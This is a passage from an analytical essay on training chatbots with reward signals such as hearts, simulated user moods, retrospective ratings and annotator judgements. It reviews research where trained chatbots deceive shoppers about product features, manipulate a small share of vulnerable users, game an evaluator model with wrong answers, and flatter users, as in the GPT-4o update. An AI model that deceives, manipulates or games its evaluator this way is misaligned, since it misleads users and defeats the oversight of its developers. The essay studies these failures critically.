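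Attitudes that people make up on the spot are harder to detect because the person does hold them, at least briefly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often assemble preferences when asked, instead of looking up a ranking they already have. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. We should therefore expect the scores of the same two answers to change, or even reverse order, when a developer rewords the instructions or replaces choices with ratings. A judgement target can in principle deal with this by specifying the question, but the developer then needs a reason to think one wording gets closer to what people really favour.

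The simplest of these errors comes from lack of information. An annotator who doesn't know the right dose of a drug may approve of a fluent answer that gives the wrong one. More time or a reference book may correct this. The problem is more serious when the missing facts lie in the future, as they do for most advice, because the evaluator then has to rely on a forecast.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the system can exploit this. An evaluator who rates advice as soon as she reads it is rating the results she expects. The chatbot can raise that rating by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic about bad advice, and training rewards both equally. In the paper's simulated shopping task, satisfaction ratings rose during training while the chatbot's usefulness to customers fell. The proposed remedy is to show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.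 Even if the simulation is inaccurate, exaggerating won't raise the chatbot's rating as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

Simulated outcomes help when the system has changed the evaluator's beliefs, but less when it has changed her values, which Kanwal and Tran think AI systems inevitably do to some extent. Suppose a woman talks to an AI companion every evening for a year and gradually comes to think that friendships are more trouble than they are worth. She then approves of its advice to stay at home, and still approves after seeing how little company she has had.

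To apply the judgement target, the developer has to decide whether to count the woman's attitude from before or after that year. Using the earlier attitude would treat every change of mind as damage, even when it came from learning something. If the later one counts, the companion can earn a high score by changing the standard it is judged by. Kanwal and Tran propose that people's values should develop in ways they endorse on reflection and that are free of manipulation. The second condition is needed because the woman would reflect on her year with values that the companion helped to form, so the first may not catch this case.

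## Rewarding signs of good feeling

Researchers at Meta and Tencent have trained chatbots on rewards that come close to the feeling target. Meta used the hearts people add to messages, and Tencent used the moods of simulated users. Neither reward directly measures how anyone felt, so the two projects show what happens when a developer rewards signs of good feeling, and how the results depend on when the developer reads those signs.

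### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

People who use Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. Only about 0.1% of messages do, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which one message in ten had a heart. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, so the labels can't separate displeasure from indifference, which a measure of feeling should do.

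The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages with hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people can feel drawn to things that give them little pleasure, so users may return to a chatbot without enjoying it much.

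The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts. But none of those versions had been trained against this reward model, so the result doesn't show how well it would predict hearts for a chatbot that had been.

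Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), both based on the judgements of expert annotators. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
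| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The smaller rise is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats prompts as independent even when one person may have sent many of them.

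Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a score with no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better measure. It predicts that if two answers differ by 0.25, the gap between the first and last versions, evaluators would choose the more helpful one about 56% of the time, a noticeable but moderate loss. Safety also got slightly worse. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, and filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped.

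### What a heart reports

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often use a heart to close a conversation. The heart-trained chatbots learned to close conversations too. One replied to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the largest weight on hearts replied with one goodbye after another. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When a user was having a bad day, the original asked what was on their mind, while a heart-trained version offered reassurance and a list of resources.

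A heart could mean that a message made someone feel good, that they approve of it, or that they are politely saying goodbye. The researchers' reading of the training data suggests that people use hearts in all three ways. People gave hearts to encouraging messages, factual answers that seemed correct, and messages that ended a conversation on a positive note.

The word "bye" probably explains little of the 28% rise in hearts. Even if adding it doubles a message's chance of a heart, using it in 2.8% of messages instead of 0.72% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Other endings, such as "Have a wonderful day!", may have added more. But the most visible change was a more cheerful tone throughout, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

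Cheerful messages might get more hearts because they cheer people up, or because people return warmth out of habit, as they do when they smile back at a shop assistant. Han and colleagues didn't measure anyone's mood, so their results fit both explanations. Meta could test this by asking a random sample of users how they feel ten minutes after a conversation, and comparing the original chatbot with the heart-trained ones. If the heart-trained chatbots got more hearts but their users felt no better, that would suggest training had increased a sign of good feeling without improving how people felt.

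If the reward model is supposed to measure how users feel, a heart that only means goodbye is an elicitation error. The repeated goodbyes to the user typing gibberish look more like fitting error, since few people would give a heart to the fifth farewell in a row. A model that predicted hearts more accurately would give those messages low scores, but it would still reward a well-timed goodbye that made nobody feel better. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. This should stop the chatbot from saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation, but it wouldn't make hearts better evidence of feeling.

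The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. We should expect this weakness in a reward based on immediate reactions, and the strawberry farmer's thumbs-up had it too.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces real users with a language model that simulates them. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem such as stress over studying or a quarrel, and a hidden goal for the conversation. After every reply from the chatbot, the simulator estimates how the user would feel and raises or lowers an emotion score between 0 and 100 by up to 10 points. The reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100. One passage also describes rewarding the current score at each turn, but the account of the experiments mentions only the final score.

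The researchers trained a small language model on 500 such situations. Its average final score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The trained model was about as good at mathematics and coding as before. It learned to offer more praise and empathy, but still rarely gave advice.

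Wang and colleagues checked whether the chatbot raised its score by writing longer replies and concluded that it didn't. However, versions trained without reasoning before each reply tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you". A bigger concern is that the same language model simulated the users in training and in the main test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what raises scores with this simulator rather than what pleases people.

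The ordinary simulated users often responded well to general encouragement, even when it ignored what they wanted from the conversation. The researchers also built a second simulator with more demanding users, who hid their feelings and responded well only to replies that gave them what they wanted. With these users, the best chatbot scored 59.6 instead of 79.2. A harder test should lower any chatbot's score, so the drop isn't proof of gaming, but it suggests that the higher score depended partly on users who were easy to please.

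The simulator's instructions define the emotion score as a mixture of emotion and participation, and the simulator also has to judge whether each reply fits the user's purpose. A high score can mean that the user is enjoying the conversation, is absorbed in it, or is getting what they came for. In 66 of the 500 training situations, the user wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, and in another 57 they want praise. In these cases the chatbot can get a high reward by agreeing with the user, whatever the facts. In 132 others, the user wants a critical analysis or help reflecting on what happened, so flattery should work less well.

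Wang and colleagues report that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire and with ratings of how empathetic individual replies are. This is some reason to trust the simulator as a judge of ordinary chatbots, but a weaker reason for training a chatbot on its scores, because the chatbot may over-optimise them.

### How a final score can reverse the ranking

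Rewarding only the last emotion score causes a further problem, which would remain even if the simulator were perfect. Suppose two users start at 50 and each receive five replies:

| Conversation | Emotion score after each reply | Sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light chat | 60, 70, 70, 65, 60 | 325 | 60 |
| Difficult talk | 40, 45, 50, 60, 70 | 265 | 70 |

The light chat contains 60 points more good feeling than the difficult talk, but the difficult talk gets the higher reward, 0.70 against 0.60. Moving the scale's neutral point would not change which conversation contains more good feeling, because the two are equally long.

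The final score may still be the better guide if the mood at the end lasts. Suppose each user stays at their final score after the conversation. For each additional period the length of one reply, the difficult talk then gains 10 points on the light chat, so it draws level after six periods and is ahead from then on. If both users are back to normal within a few minutes, the light chat stays ahead. A developer who wants to reward feeling over time therefore needs to know how long moods last after a conversation, and a simulated user that exists only during the conversation can't provide this information.

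### Experienced and remembered utility

We can ask real users about a conversation later, but their answers depend on memory. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues distinguish several things economists might mean by "utility". Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, and total utility adds up these moments, as the feeling target does. Both are forms of experienced utility. Remembered utility is how good or bad a person later judges the whole episode to have been. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in the person's choices.

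They illustrate the difference with a man who has severe amnesia and two toasters. One toaster gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so the next morning he has no preference between the toasters. A reward model trained on his choices would give both toasters the same score, as would one trained on ratings he gave after forgetting the shock.

People with ordinary memories make smaller mistakes of the same kind. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which people judged how unpleasant an experience had been for someone else. They saw discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that the other person had supposedly made every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the final 4 only adds five more minutes of discomfort.

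| Discomfort ratings | Total | Average of the worst and last ratings | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 | 4 |

The judgements fit the average of the worst and last ratings, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. A system trained to minimise either that average or the last rating would choose the longer episode, even though it involves more discomfort in total.

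The cold-water experiment, in which most of the 32 participants chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials, tests this explanation more closely. If people chose the longer trial because it ended better, those whose pain hardly fell during the extra 30 seconds should have had no reason to prefer it. Of the 21 people whose pain fell by at least two points on the 15-level meter, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking for ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 people still chose the longer one, so giving ratings didn't cause the effect.

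On average, the participants knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little influence on their choices. They also tended to misremember the longer trial as less cold at its coldest point.

### What later ratings miss

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports the full results of the colonoscopy experiment. Patients who had the longer procedure reported less pain in the last three minutes, averaging 1.7 out of 10 compared with 2.5, and later rated the whole procedure 4.4 instead of 4.9. Over about five years, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history and findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the longer procedure, but the data were consistent with an increase of anywhere from 2% to 96%.

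In the same study, patients' later ratings correlated 0.56 with average pain during the procedure, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes, and only 0.10 with the length of the procedure. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from many studies and found a similar pattern. Peaks and ends predicted later evaluations about as well as the overall average did, and duration had almost no effect.

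A later rating can therefore be fairly good evidence of an experience's average intensity but almost no evidence of how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately about the average feeling and the duration. A chatbot's developer already has a record of the duration, so they could ask only about the average feeling and multiply it by the duration.

Multiplying the average by the length of the conversation would create a new problem, because any conversation with a positive average would score higher by going on longer. Suppose Leo talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes at an average of +2, for a total of 40. If the chatbot had ended the conversation after ten minutes at +3, he would have gone for a ten-minute walk at +4, for a total of 70. The feeling target counts the walk, but the developer has no record of it, so they would see only 30 points and train the chatbot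 to keep him talking.

Most of the classic experiments involved short, unpleasant episodes, so they may exaggerate how badly people remember their feelings in everyday life. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, asked 1,889 people how they felt several times a day for four weeks, then asked them to look back on how they had felt. Extreme and recent experiences had too much influence on people's later answers, but how much depended on the wording of the question. Whole weeks that were extreme or recent had more influence than single moments.

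Other findings suggest that the peak-end rule has limits. According to a summary in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, peaks and ends lose much of their influence between three and seven weeks after an event. In samples from three countries, people's ratings of an ordinary day depended mostly on how it felt on average, with longer parts counting for more, and hardly at all on how it ended. A mild half-hour with a chatbot may be more like an ordinary day than like a colonoscopy. A developer could check by asking some users how they feel during a conversation and comparing their answers with what they say about it the next day.

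Even when a better ending improves how people remember an experience, it may be wrong to exploit this. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, objects that doctors who lengthen a painful procedure without explaining why deprive patients of an informed choice. Explaining it might spoil the effect, though Armitage accepts that more patients might return for useful tests. A chatbot's warm goodbye causes no pain, so the objection is weaker there, but there is also less benefit to justify the practice. If the goodbye only improves the user's rating of a tedious conversation, the company may be the only one to benefit.

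### Signals from the body

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would continuously record how much pleasure a person felt. If the recording were plotted as a curve, the area under it between two times would be the person's happiness over that period. Kahneman and colleagues thought that measuring subtle facial expressions and bodily signs of stress could supplement people's reports of their feelings.

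A camera or wristband could solve some of the problems with hearts and later ratings. It could take a reading every second, so people wouldn't have to remember how they felt, and it would cover the 99.9% of messages that get no heart. The agreement between doctors and colonoscopy patients suggested that observers can recognize strong pain from outward signs. In the same study, an observer estimated 53 patients' discomfort every minute, and the peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations.

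Outward signs can be ambiguous. A racing pulse can come from delight or alarm, and people smile when they are embarrassed. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once proposed rewarding superintelligent machines for people's smiles, but a chatbot rewarded this way could learn to embarrass people. A developer should therefore check again after training whether smiles match users' reports of how they feel.

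Such a check uses people's reports as the standard, but reports can be wrong too. A camera might have detected the anger that the husband in Schwitzgebel's example denied, and a developer who trusted his report would have concluded that the camera was wrong.

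## Rewarding the judgements of evaluators

Even a perfect mood sensor would measure only how people feel, so a developer who wants to reward accuracy, or anything else users may not notice, needs evaluators to judge the answers. But some evaluators may have no opinion to report.

### Ratings without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same survey question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion on the issue but answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

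Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the labels behind reward models contain non-attitudes too. They distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from people who gave the same chatbot answer different scores on a 100-point scale:

| Kind of response | What the annotator does | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Discard it or give it less weight |
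| Constructed preference | Forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the answer or the task | A reply that only repeats the question, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with the user's view of people who lead insurrections, rated 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

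One rating can't show which kind it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks that require several ratings from the same person:

- Temporal consistency: does she give the same answer a similar score on another occasion?
- Framing consistency: does her score survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Order consistency: does she choose the same answer when the two options swap places?
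- Cross-item consistency: do her responses to different questions about the same value fit together?

Failing the first check suggests a non-attitude, and failing the second suggests a constructed preference. Few existing datasets allow either check, because the same person seldom rates the same answer twice. Adding repeats would be fairly cheap. In one of their examples, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000.

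### The same person's ratings compared

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) does contain repeats. It covers 1,500 people from many countries, focuses on controversial and value-laden conversations, and links every rating to the person who gave it. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had rated two closely matching items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases.

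In about half of the 136 pairs the chatbot's answers differed, and different answers can deserve different scores, so this result doesn't mean that people contradict themselves a fifth of the time. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, the same answer and the same chatbot. Scores in those pairs differed by 35 points on average, which is strong evidence that some people give unstable ratings, but not of how common this is.

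The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. We should treat this breakdown cautiously because they called a case a non-attitude partly when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about its content, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that group. Some of the people who scored these greetings may have had a reason for changing their score, such as finding a cheerful greeting fine at the start of a conversation but irritating in the middle.

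For the framing check, Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Three pairs of requests seemed to ask for the same thing in different words, and in 17% of the comparisons a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

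The averages are more informative than this extreme case. When people rated two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% rated them more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. The differences didn't cancel out for the reactor requests, which averaged 80 and 65. A reward model trained on many people's ratings would be largely unaffected by differences that cancel out, but it would learn the reactor gap as if it were a difference in harm. A single researcher judged the two reactor requests equivalent, and the reactor result depends on that judgement being right.

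### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in *PluriHarms* and moved average ratings by about 13 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6 or 7 points.

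The verdicts came from simulated panels of five annotators. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when Li and colleagues drew panels only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts. They chose prompts that included many borderline cases, where a few votes can change the result, so we should expect fewer changes on ordinary requests.

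The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt. In this analysis, people count as inconsistent if their ratings within one topic, such as self-harm, vary about as much as their ratings of requests picked at random. But requests on one topic can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who read carefully, and gave a lower rating to a question about the risks of self-harm from a person trying to avoid them, would look less consistent than someone who rated every question on the topic 95. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half gave higher ratings.

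Consistency checks are therefore of limited use. If someone rates the same text 10 and 100 for no apparent reason, at least one of those ratings is poor evidence of a stable attitude. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer can pass every check. Two annotators who disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other comforting can also both pass. A person who changes her rating after thinking harder will fail the check for consistency over time, although her second rating is closer to a considered attitude.

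Developers also can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person. Li and colleagues found that traits such as education and experience of online abuse weakly predicted how harmful people thought the requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues found no trait that usefully predicted which annotators would be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

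### Explaining a choice nobody made

Asking annotators for their reasons may not reveal whether they have real preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the page that asked for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. People noticed only 9% of these swaps.

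One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the rejected answer was swapped in, the person praised it as specific and accurate, though it called Lucifer a planet. Other people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have partly remembered it even when they didn't report the swap.

This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. People saw only one answer when they wrote their explanations, and many probably trusted the page. Ordinary labelling software doesn't swap answers, so the 91% rate of unnoticed swaps is not an error rate for labels. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more worrying because guessing would give about 50%.

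### Random choices and habits

When evaluators label answers they have no real preference between, the damage depends on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose 90% of the people who have a real preference between answers A and B favour A. If every label reports a real preference, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than B's.

Now suppose 40% of the labels are coin flips. A's share of the labels becomes

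0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

and the gap falls to about 1.05. A still has the higher score. But if the people behind those 40% of labels always pick B because it is longer, A's share is only 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the gap is about 0.16. Once such people supply more than about 44% of the labels, B scores higher, although nine in ten people with an opinion prefer A.

Close calls are much easier to reverse:

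| Real preferences for A | Score gap with no bad labels | With 40% coin flips | With 40% always picking B | Share of habitual choices that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 44% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.58 | 17% |

Shrinking the gaps between scores affects training even when the order stays the same. Training balances the scores against a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model, so halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β. If the random labels are spread evenly, a developer can roughly compensate by choosing a smaller β, but no choice of β will correct a reversed order.

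Wu tested how bad labels affect reward models by swapping some labels before training. Swapping 20% of labels is equivalent, on average, to replacing 40% with coin flips, because half the coin flips land on the original choice. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when Wu swapped 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. In the example with a 90% majority, the gap would halve with about 19% swapped.

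A developer might not notice the effect of wrong labels. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points, as we should expect if most gaps shrink without changing sign. Wu also found that swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. People with weak preferences are probably the most likely to choose at random or from habit, so real errors may be concentrated in the labels with small gaps, where they do the most harm.

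When Wu swapped half of the labels, they no longer contained any information about quality. In theory, the reward model should then give all answers equal scores, but its scores tended to rise with length, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels. Random labels may therefore do more harm than this theory predicts, because a reward model can favour longer answers even if no annotator did.

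### Judging advice before and after the outcome

An evaluator with a real and stable preference can still lack the facts. Liang and colleagues, whose simulated shopping assistant earned higher ratings as it became less useful, distinguish two ways of valuing advice:

foresight value = average utility of the outcomes the evaluator expects

hindsight value = average utility of the outcomes a simulator predicts

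Making a bad product sound good raises only the foresight value.

In the main experiment, a customer needs a product with a certain feature and chooses among three options. The chatbot has a table of all the products' features, while the customer has to ask. Liang and colleagues then measure how well the purchase turned out:

- Buying nothing gives a utility of 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature gives −1.
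- Buying a suitable product gives the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

One customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one would give a utility of 1 and buying the other about 0.77. The third cost $1,010, and the table didn't list its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that this one had 8K too, and the customer bought it. A customer who believes this expects a utility of 1 but gets −1 if the television doesn't have 8K.

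Liang and colleagues trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A larger language model played both the customers and the evaluators. In one version it judged each conversation immediately. In the other it first learned, from a simulated outcome, whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. For one of the trained models, the results were:

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction rating, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
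|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. On average, customers would have done better by buying nothing. Simulated hindsight raised the average a lot, to 0.18, but that is still only a little better than buying nothing. In some scenarios none of the products is suitable, so even a perfect assistant couldn't reach an average of 1.

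The simulator didn't need to be very good. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with the same small model they were training as the assistant, true utility was still 0.12.

### What human shoppers noticed

Liang and colleagues also tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person used one of the chatbots for one shopping task, rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

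| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so people couldn't tell from the conversation which chatbot was serving them well. This is good evidence for the prediction about missing facts, because the same people gave the second ratings a few minutes later, and only what they knew had changed. The stakes were low, however, because the researchers had assigned the requirements and the products were imaginary. Someone who has spent $1,000 on the wrong television might change their rating by more, or look for reasons to be happy with it.

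The training used no human evaluators. To check the simulated ones, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios, and the language model's judgement matched the majority's every time. This is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because a simulator that matched the majority only three times in four would still match it on all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

Hindsight also helps only with facts the evaluator eventually learns. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models, priced at $950 and $770, were suitable, but the chatbot trained with simulated hindsight said only the $950 one was. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain, since the simulated outcome covered only the product bought. When evaluators also learned about the other products, this kind of omission could reduce their approval of the chatbot.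 A developer who adopts the judgement target therefore has to decide how much evaluators should know about the alternatives, as well as about what happened.

### Changing what the evaluator believes

Besides failing to correct customers' mistakes, the shopping chatbots made false and unsupported claims themselves. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it said the product had the feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, training on immediate satisfaction raised the share of conversations with this false claim from 12% to 68%. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, unsupported claims rose from 21% to 85%.

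The training doesn't seem to have made the model worse at recognising the facts. The researchers estimated the model's confidence in each statement from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and these estimates changed less than its claims to customers did. More accurate product information would therefore not have fixed the problem, because the reward favoured optimistic claims whether or not they were true.

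An average can hide this behaviour if only some evaluators are easy to influence. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

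Automated evaluators are open to influence too. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between answers, then pressed them to change their choices. Among the thirteen models with clean results, the median model did so 91% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model's reward depended on whether an evaluator model accepted its solutions to reasoning problems. Accuracy improved at first. With much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator would accept. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. This remedy is harder to apply where developers most need judgement, because few questions about careers or relationships have known correct answers.

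Evidence from real users is less direct. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to study conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had chosen to rate. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or important personal decisions over to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

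Approval depended on whether users seemed to realise that something had gone wrong. It was above average in conversations where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and later saying "it wasn't me". This resembles the drop in the shoppers' second ratings. But the classifiers often relied on expressions of regret to identify the second group, so its low ratings partly result from how the researchers defined it. The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

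Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more replies did not substantially change how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgement. The reward model was therefore less biased towards such replies than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it offered little protection against them. Waiting for users to report regret would offer only some protection, because the users who had come away with false beliefs did not know they had anything to regret.

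## Flattery and AI companionship as tests of the two accounts

A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may mean that it felt good or that she thinks it was right. On a feeling account, people reward flattery because it is pleasant, and training goes wrong because the pleasure fades or leaves them worse off later. On a judgement account, they reward it because they believe it, and training goes wrong because they lack the facts. Both accounts predict the same thumbs-up, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

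### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believed these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't report training the same update without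 the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. The users seemed to like it. But a model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them whether or not it has improved, so this was weak evidence of improvement. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

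The testers' unease was closer to a considered judgement than to a report of displeasure. They were experienced model designers who knew the company's written standards for the model's behaviour, even if they couldn't say exactly which one the model had broken.

The users' ratings are harder to classify. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users may have enjoyed the praise at first and found it unsettling after a few days, in which case measuring their feelings for longer would have revealed the problem. Or they may have believed the praise, in which case they would have needed to learn that it was undeserved. OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations by asking the same users a week later how the conversations had left them feeling and whether the answers had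 been right.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people who realised their confidence rested on ChatGPT's flattery lost motivation and began to question their work, while others valued the validation. People who write about these experiences may not be typical, but their accounts show that learning the facts can change how someone feels as well as what they think.

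### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from 11 language models with people's replies to the same requests for personal advice. Another language model classified whether each reply explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do. According to the abstract, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which seems to mean about one and a half times as often.

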